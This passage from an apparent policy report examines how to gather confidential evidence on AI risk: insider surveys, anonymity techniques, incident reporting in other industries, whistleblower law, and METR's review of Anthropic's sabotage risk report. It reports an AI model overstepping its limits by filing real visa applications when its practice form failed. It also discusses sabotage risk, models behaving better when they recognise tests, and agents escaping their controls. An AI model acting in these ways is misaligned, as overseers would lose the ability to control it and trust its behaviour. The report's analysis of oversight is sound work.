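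Letting participants review their quotations protects them, but someone who speaks freely in an interview may remove their most revealing remark after seeing it in print. Field and colleagues also promised to delete the anonymised transcripts when the research ended. This prevents a later leak, but it means that other researchers can't check how the team interpreted the interviews. That matters because one person developed the categories and assigned the interviews to them, with help from an AI system for the charts.

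The AI system was Anthropic's Claude, and the researchers recorded the calls on Google Meet. Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, so some may have confided in an interviewer through their own employer's product. The transcripts Claude read had no names, and there is no sign that either company looked at the material, but a nervous employee might want to know about these arrangements before agreeing to talk. An appendix also names the university of a student whom the participant list describes only by role, a slip that could identify someone in a small team.

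### What the 14% who agreed can represent

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them, or about 14%. Of those 25, 20 were worried about automated research. The share of all 182 who were worried could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the others were, to 97%, if all of them were.

The people the researchers invited weren't a random sample of the industry either, because all three ways of finding them favoured those who had already thought about the subject. Seven of the 25 came from a search for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts and referrals. An engineer who considers the subject a distraction is less likely to write a paper about it or come to mind when a colleague is asked for names. The researchers did ask participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which probably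 brought in more varied opinions.

The study could also easily have missed minority views because it included only seven current company employees. If 10% of such employees held a particular opinion, there would be a 48% chance that none of the seven did. The interviews are useful for learning what some insiders believe and why, but not for establishing how common those beliefs are.

### Why company researchers and academics disagreed

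Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI systems' difficulty in recognising original ideas. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the lead interviewer lists three explanations participants gave for the disagreement: people who expect this automation may be more likely to join AI companies, company staff have seen first-hand how progress exceeded expectations, and companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

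Recruitment may also shift overall staff opinion over time. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that labs were increasingly hiring people who were more interested in making models capable than in addressing risks. If that continued, a yearly survey could show concern falling even if no employee had changed their mind. An organiser would need to survey the same people each year, or at least ask respondents how long they had worked at their lab.

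The interviews suggest that academics have their own reasons to keep quiet. One participant said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought they might lose funding. Company researchers, however, said that their leaders encouraged such discussions. A promise of anonymity may therefore have increased academics' candour on this subject more than insiders', so academics may not be a neutral standard for measuring insiders' bias.

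### Checking an insider without identifying them

An interviewer can check where someone works before removing their name, but this is much harder if the organiser never learns the name. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, faced this problem in a survey of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey asks about their awareness of safety concerns, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle complaints. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

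The core survey takes about five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. AIWI says it doesn't track respondents' IP addresses and advises them to use a personal device on a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to make their company look good.

To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is replying, looks for contradictory answers, and asks about trivial details that only someone inside the industry should know. A few such questions could stop people who are guessing. With five questions and four possible answers to each, a guesser would have less than a 2% chance of getting at least four right. But a former employee or a well-informed journalist might pass easily, and a new employee might fail.

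These questions can also reveal an employer that the respondent chose not to name, for example if only OpenAI staff could answer one of them correctly. A separate survey link for each team would further narrow down who the respondent is. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection", but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it records how someone moves through the questions but not where they connect from. Still, AI company employees are unusually likely to notice the discrepancy, and it could make them trust the survey less.

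Stronger checks may expose respondents to their employers. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* considers a service that confirms where a whistleblower works by checking that they are on the company's network. The company usually runs that network, so it can generally see which websites its employees visit. An organiser could instead send a confirmation link to a work email address, but this would leave a message in a mailbox the employer controls.

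A technique called a blind signature can separate the identity check from the survey:

1. The employee's device creates a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An independent verifier checks the employee's identity and job, then digitally signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves the original number with a valid signature.
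4. The employee submits this number with their answers. The organiser checks the signature and rejects any number that someone has already used.

The verifier knows who received a signature and the organiser knows which numbers were used, but they couldn't match the numbers to people even if they compared records. Timing could still reveal who gave a response, for example if only one person got a signature that day and the response arrived ten minutes later. The organiser also couldn't ask follow-up questions unless respondents left a way to contact them.

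A few impostors, like false confessions, distort the results most when an experience is rare. If 5 of 100 real employees have had the experience, adding five impostors who all claim to have had it would raise the measured share from 5% to 9.5%. Weak checks on who is responding matter less for opinions that half the respondents share.

The widely reported figure that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent about safety is not usable as evidence. It comes from a marketing agency, and *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes it as also counting people who kept quiet about a model's capability or accuracy.

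### What a signature shows

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories that day. In this copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) are anonymous, with only their employer shown. The total number of signatories had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

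A reader can't check an entry that says only "Anonymous" and a company name, so its value depends on how well the organisers verified it. The organisers knew at least some names that they didn't publish. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said they had signed with their real name, but the organisers preferred to list the pseudonym. Even without the anonymous entries, the statement would have had 867 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

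Signing was probably not very risky for many of these people, because Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Someone who signed before knowing about the endorsement took more of a risk. Almost a quarter of signatories still withheld their names, which is striking for such a moderate request. Some may have worried about their managers or wanted to avoid public attention. Presumably even more would want anonymity before criticising their own company.

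The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates by Andrew Trask of how many employees signed at three companies, using staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google may be too high, because the staff estimate seems to cover only DeepMind while the signatories include people from other parts of Google. The differences between companies also don't show that Anthropic's employees are five times as worried as Google's. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which may have made it easier for their staff to sign. The 96% of staff at the three companies who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the statement.

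Those who did sign had very different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build uncontrollable, smarter-than-human systems "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI development without proper planning could do more harm than good, but wanted governments to study a slowdown before a crisis.

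As thezvi points out, the statement's wording let people sign without agreeing on when to slow down or how large the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". A stronger statement would have revealed more about what each signatory believed, but fewer people would probably have signed it. Jacob Coxon signed under his own name in July, and nobody could have told from his signature that he would resign from Anthropic in September with a much starker warning.

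People also sign statements to try to change something. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it makes the list of signatures less like a survey. Researchers can find out what signatures mean by asking the signatories. Struckman and Kupiec did this in *Why They're Worried* (2023) with early signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

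### Comparing public and private answers

In 2025, most of Field and colleagues' participants privately expressed much the same concern that more than 1,300 employees publicly endorsed in 2026. General worry about automated research is therefore not much of a secret. But the interview questions mostly covered expectations and opinions, which insiders can often discuss openly. Anonymity might matter more for questions about failed tests or ignored warnings.

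Field and colleagues didn't compare what their participants told them with what the same people had said in public. AIWI can't make this comparison for respondents who don't identify themselves. It would be valuable because it could measure the strategic shift in someone's public answer without anyone knowing the true risk:

**public answer − private answer = public shift − private shift**

The truth and the person's honest error are part of both answers, so they cancel out when the interview answer is subtracted from the public one. If an employee says 2% in public and 8% in a fully candid interview, the public shift is −6 percentage points. If the employee still holds back in the interview and says 5%, the measured difference is only −3 points, half the actual shift.

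The two answers would have to be about the same event and given at about the same time, since a new model could change the employee's mind between them. People may also repeat their public figure in private, as economic forecasters often seem to. An organiser could reduce this problem by collecting private estimates first, then inviting participants to publish one. The number who declined would also be informative, although some might decline because they dislike publicity.

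Field has proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run a permanent programme of anonymised interviews with researchers at leading companies. Interviewing the same people for years could show when their private views moved away from their public ones. The programme would need to link each person's answers over time, so participants would have to trust a government agency, or an independent key-holder, with a record of what they privately thought of their employers.

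## How do aviation, nuclear power and medicine collect confidential safety information?

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and hospital staff also see dangers that outsiders don't, and those who admit them can lose their licence or job, or be sued. All three industries have run confidential reporting systems for years. These systems mostly collect accounts of what has already gone wrong, the kind of evidence that panels on AI risk have most lacked.

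### Aviation: reports to an agency that can't punish

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

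The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes misgivings in the industry about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforces aviation rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, with FAA funding.

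Anyone can send a report, though most come from pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and mechanics. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. The reporter fills in a form, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
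4. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as a dated receipt and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove any other identifying details, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

NASA knows who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions, then discards the information an employer or a court might want. The analysts are mostly active or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline while they are analysts.

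The FAA won't use a safety report to penalise anyone, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It can still record a violation it learns about in another way, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found another one by the same person in the previous five years.

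For example, NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a private pilot's account of straying half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. If the FAA had noticed, a pilot with a clean record could have avoided a penalty by showing the dated strip. Linda Connell of ASRS told General Aviation News (2012) that asking people to be open and then prosecuting them "would doom it from the beginning".

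The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or violations that show someone isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so people have the least protection when they describe the worst events. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody's confidentiality had been breached since NASA began running the system.

Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports and sends alerts about hazards to whoever can fix them. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. But NASA can't order anyone to act. In a report NASA published in August 2026, a controller begged for changes to a dangerous approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey and wrote that "controllers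 have been screaming about this for years".

### Why more reports don't mean more danger

The number of reports to ASRS has grown enormously, apart from a sharp fall during the pandemic:

| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| First years | About 400 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 |

Nobody would conclude that flying became 39% safer in 2020, because there were far fewer flights. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to send them:

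**reports = events × share of events that people report**

Suppose there are 20,000 near misses in a year and people report 30% of them to NASA, or 6,000. If near misses then fall to 15,000 but growing trust in the system raises the share reported to 50%, NASA receives 7,500 reports, a quarter more than before, even though near misses have fallen by a quarter.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Monthly reports to a separate voluntary programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell from 210 to 146 between January and June 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, winter weather may have raised the earlier figures, or fewer people may have bothered to report.

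The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends, partly because NASA doesn't investigate most of them. The FAA also notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. These pilots have little reason to lie, so even candid reports can be inaccurate.

The growth in reports is fairly good evidence that aviation workers trust NASA. There is less evidence about how much safer the reports have made flying. NASA says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments and to the development of collision-warning equipment, but it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Aircraft, navigation and training also improved over the same 50 years.

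### Nuclear power: ratings for chief executives only

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Owners of other US nuclear plants realised that one company's accident could ruin them all, and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unusual, because the companies oversee INPO but have given it the authority to pressure them.

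INPO gets its information mainly from companies, whereas ASRS relies on individual workers. Plants send INPO data on their equipment, power output and safety events, and review teams visit regularly. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry on INPO's digital platform. INPO doesn't need to hide a plant's name from other members, because its method depends on members knowing which plants are doing badly.

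INPO also gives each plant an overall rating, which chief executives see in private. They have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face the heads of other companies that could suffer from an accident there.

A poor review can also cost a plant money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that plants must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, and that INPO's inspections influence their premiums. Three Mile Island's owner had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident, so insurance alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

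Plants that undergo confidential reviews must still follow the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can revoke their licences. NRC staff can read INPO's plant reviews, but the commission generally avoids taking copies that might become public records. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that had requested them. INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily on condition that the NRC kept them private.

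In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees presents INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. But even in his account, peer pressure sometimes needed the regulator's help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites his description of how INPO got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. It also cites his later work with Gunningham, which argued that companies need a constant threat of tougher regulation to keep policing one another.

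Because INPO's ratings are secret, people who live near a plant can't find out whether its peers consider it one of the worst in the country. They can read the NRC's inspection findings, but NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending a plan to reduce NRC inspections. If the NRC inspects less, the public will depend more on ratings it can't see.

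The US has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These results are better evidence of improved safety than aviation's report counts, since a plant can't easily conceal a shutdown. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there was no similar group of non-members to compare them with.

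### Medicine: keeping reports out of court

Patients who sue a US hospital can often demand its internal records, so staff have had reason not to write down their mistakes. Congress tried to change this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created a legal privilege (a rule that keeps certain evidence out of court).

Under the Act, doctors and nurses report a mistake within their hospital, which sends the report to a patient safety organisation. These outside bodies, listed by the federal health department, study reports from many hospitals and send back advice. They can share data more widely after removing details that identify patients, staff and hospitals. The privilege covers the reports and the analysis of them. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals protected material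 can be fined.

The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original documents, so a patient can still sue over the mistake itself. In rare cases, a judge can release protected material for a criminal trial.

Patients and hospitals have gone to court over whether reports required by state law can be kept confidential. Kentucky's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that a hospital couldn't use the federal Act's privilege to withhold information that the state required it to record. The federal health department took a similar view in 2016, saying that hospitals couldn't use the Act to avoid their other legal duties. Florida's Supreme Court went further in 2017, ruling that the Act didn't override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors. These decisions protect patients' access to evidence, but they make it harder for a nurse to know whether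 a particular report will stay confidential.

In 2019, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% thought the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent harm, but this figure measures only their opinion.

The inspector general also had medical reviewers examine the records of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In October 2008, just before the new privilege took full effect, 27% of these patients suffered harm from their care, and hospitals' incident reporting systems had picked up only 14% of the harmful events. In October 2018, 25% suffered harm, but hospitals had picked up about half of the events. Hospitals seem to have become much better at noticing harm but not much better at preventing it. The comparison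 doesn't isolate the Act's effect, because it covers hospitals with and without a patient safety organisation, and methods of detection also changed.

In 2008, staff failed to report many events partly because they didn't think of them as the kind of harm they should report, a problem that promising confidentiality doesn't solve.

### A NASA for artificial intelligence

AI companies have had an experience similar to United's near miss. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents of their own that nobody had noticed or disclosed before. An earlier warning from any one of them might have prompted the others to look.

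*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company's logs would therefore be a poor substitute for reports from its staff.

Several proposals would fill this gap. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) asks Congress to create a voluntary national reporting hub. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as a precedent and recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for confidential channels that would let experts study incidents, combined with partial publication or regular reports on trends to oversight bodies. In October 2026 Singapore's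 prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says that Finland and Norway expected expert talks to follow, but nobody had set a timetable.

The hospital evidence suggests that reporters would need a clear definition of a near miss. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that nuclear rules cover events that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if the system kept working and was not needed. An AI equivalent might be an agent getting past one security control before another stops it.

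It is less clear who should receive the reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. Companies may see this as closer to reporting to the FAA than to NASA. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating the companies, the regulator and the investigators, as aviation does, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicise them. An independent body would also need technical staff with no financial stake in the companies. NASA can hire retired pilots, but many former employees of AI companies still own shares in them.

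Immunity would also have to work differently for AI company employees. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, which is the penalty pilots worry about. AI company employees mostly worry about losing their jobs or shares, and no safety regulator can waive those penalties. The medical Act's ban on punishing employees who report is closer to what they need.

The FAA's waiver also covers only accidental violations, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* says that voluntary systems usually have to exclude intentional unsafe acts. Under such a rule, an engineer who reported a manager for knowingly skipping a safety test could be protected, but the manager would not be.

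### Hiding one company among a few

A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, but NASA still removed the make and model of aircraft from its database until 1995. An AI incident is much easier to trace. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic reported this itself, but if it had done so anonymously, anyone in the department who had seen the applications would have recognised the incident.

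Rivals can also identify the company behind a report more easily than other readers can, because they know which incidents weren't their own. If only three companies could have built the model described in a report, each of the two that didn't build it has only two companies left to consider.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough to contain several reports each. But if 40 incidents a year fell evenly into 20 categories, each would contain only two. Categories broad enough to hide a company's identity might show little more than that an agent had exceeded its permissions. They would also leave out the reporter's own story, which the FAA considers a rich source of information about hazards. The paper suggests varying the amount of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the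 problem or for a court.

Companies may also withhold details to protect trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing these secrets can cause under-reporting, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that competition law may make companies wary of cooperating. A full account of how an AI agent escaped its controls could also teach attackers to do the same. But a warning can be useful without the full account. In 1974, other pilots needed to know that crews were misreading a particular clearance, but not which airline had discovered it.

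The small number of leading AI developers would be an advantage for a body like INPO, since their heads could easily meet. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that these companies share a reputation, as nuclear plants do, and that a disaster at one could turn the public against them all. It describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a possible beginning, but one with "a very long way to go". It also proposes compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies. In 1975 Congress passed a law that made US nuclear companies share the cost of a major accident, but they would have to pay only after it happened, and they didn't create INPO until after Three Mile Island. Regular premiums, which are due before any accident, might get companies' attention sooner.

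Newcomers might not join such a body. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. The problem could be worse in AI, because many dangerous incidents may not involve a leading developer. Matias and Zhang point to a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Frontier companies might not know about such an attack, even if they were completely frank with one another.

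Reporting systems also work better when a regulator might discover an incident anyway. European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reports, requires names to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for AI. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current AI rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent investigators examine them. For example, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

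A pilot who thinks the FAA has probably seen a mistake on radar has a strong reason to report it to NASA in exchange for immunity. If an AI company would be fined $10 million for an incident but thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will find out, immunity is worth about $500,000 to it. A company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars could easily decide that reporting would cost it more than that.

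## How can an AI risk assessment use confidential lab evidence and still be held to account?

AI companies already share some confidential information with governments, one another and outside reviewers. An assessment that relies on this information is accountable only if someone outside the company can check the judgement, ask for the reasons behind it and impose consequences if it is careless or false. Because the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on people with access to it.

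### Who sees what

Five main routes carry information out of the companies with their cooperation.

| Route | Who sees the evidence | What the public sees | Who can challenge the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Government testers | Whatever results the institute or company publishes | The institute, but it can't block a release |
| EU code of practice | The EU AI Office | Summaries, in some cases | The AI Office, which can demand information and impose fines |
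| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety policies and a report on each new model | The state attorney general |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | Very little | Other members |
| Outside review | A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement | A redacted company report and the reviewer's opinion | The reviewer, within the terms of the agreement |

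The government institutes depend on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Companies may share more when they don't fear a penalty, but an institute that publishes a harsh result could get less access next time.

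The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models. They have to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercial secrets. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

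SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, is the most useful of these routes for learning about unreleased models. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form.

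If a company redacts a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. However, a finding that the company had misled the public could cost it much more.

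The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help one company avoid another's mistake, but it does little for accountability because outsiders can't tell what the members have shared or whether anyone acted on it.

### The law on whistleblowing

Employees can also disclose information without their company's agreement. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel and forbids them to retaliate. Employees may instead go straight to a public authority, but they can go to the press only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the AI Office runs an encrypted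 channel for reports. But an engineer whose contract is with a San Francisco company may find it hard to enforce European protections.

US federal law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but many AI risks fall outside it, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), an employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety policy might have no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would require AI companies to set up internal reporting channels.

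SB 53 partly closes this gap by making large developers follow the safety policies they publish. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct.

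Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive gives employees a general right to share company secrets with a university's expert panel. An employee who described an unpublished test to such a panel could still be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, even if the panel kept all its promises. The organiser would need the company's permission or would have to refer the employee to an authority the law recognises.

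Legal protection also doesn't help much against a manager who quietly stops giving someone interesting work. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. In July 2025 AIWI found that five of the six companies it examined hadn't published their whistleblowing policies, so staff couldn't easily compare them. The Information reported that one company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had since updated their policies. The same companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

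### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public example of outsiders using confidential company evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means an AI system acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in the code of future models.

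METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the review process. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and asked for more information on over two dozen points. It sent Anthropic its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. The updated review lists the two significant and six minor criticisms that METR dropped because of the revisions, so readers can see what the company changed.

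METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but was less convinced by Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the model could hide harmful goals from the company's tests, but METR was uncertain. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and METR thought Anthropic hadn't investigated this enough.

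Anthropic removed five passages from the public version. METR examined what kind of information they contained, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the removed text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, though METR said one of these was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label.

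METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. METR also said that the redacted material had little influence on its own conclusions. This is much more useful to readers than an unexplained redaction, because they learn that the public argument depends mostly on what they can see.

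But METR assessed only the five redactions. Anthropic had shared other information in private messages, and METR didn't judge whether each piece belonged in the public report. In those messages, Anthropic revealed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. Anthropic also explained why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR withdrew a criticism as a result, but readers never learn the explanation, so they can't judge whether METR was right to accept it.

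Anthropic had considerable control over what METR could publish. Under a nondisclosure agreement, the company checked METR's review for sensitive information, and METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR described this as part of a trial and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

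A veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them harsh, and companies blocked two of the harsh ones. Readers would see eight reviews, only one of them harsh. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. That makes the veto less dangerous, but a reviewer might still soften a draft to avoid being blocked.

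METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. However, it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. It also depends on companies for access to their evidence, which may give it a stronger reason to stay on good terms with them than payment would.

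Anthropic still largely controls the arrangement. Its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers redactions, the selection of external reviewers and their access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't. METR later reviewed two sections of the report anyway.

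### What METR found in a staff survey

METR's work on another Anthropic report shows how badly a company can handle its insiders' judgement. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could soon automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

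In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct its report, which it probably would not have done if METR had been unable to ask about the survey.

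Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, so it would not have caught an employee who had wrongly ticked "unlikely". The follow-ups also meant that the company knew who had said what, and METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

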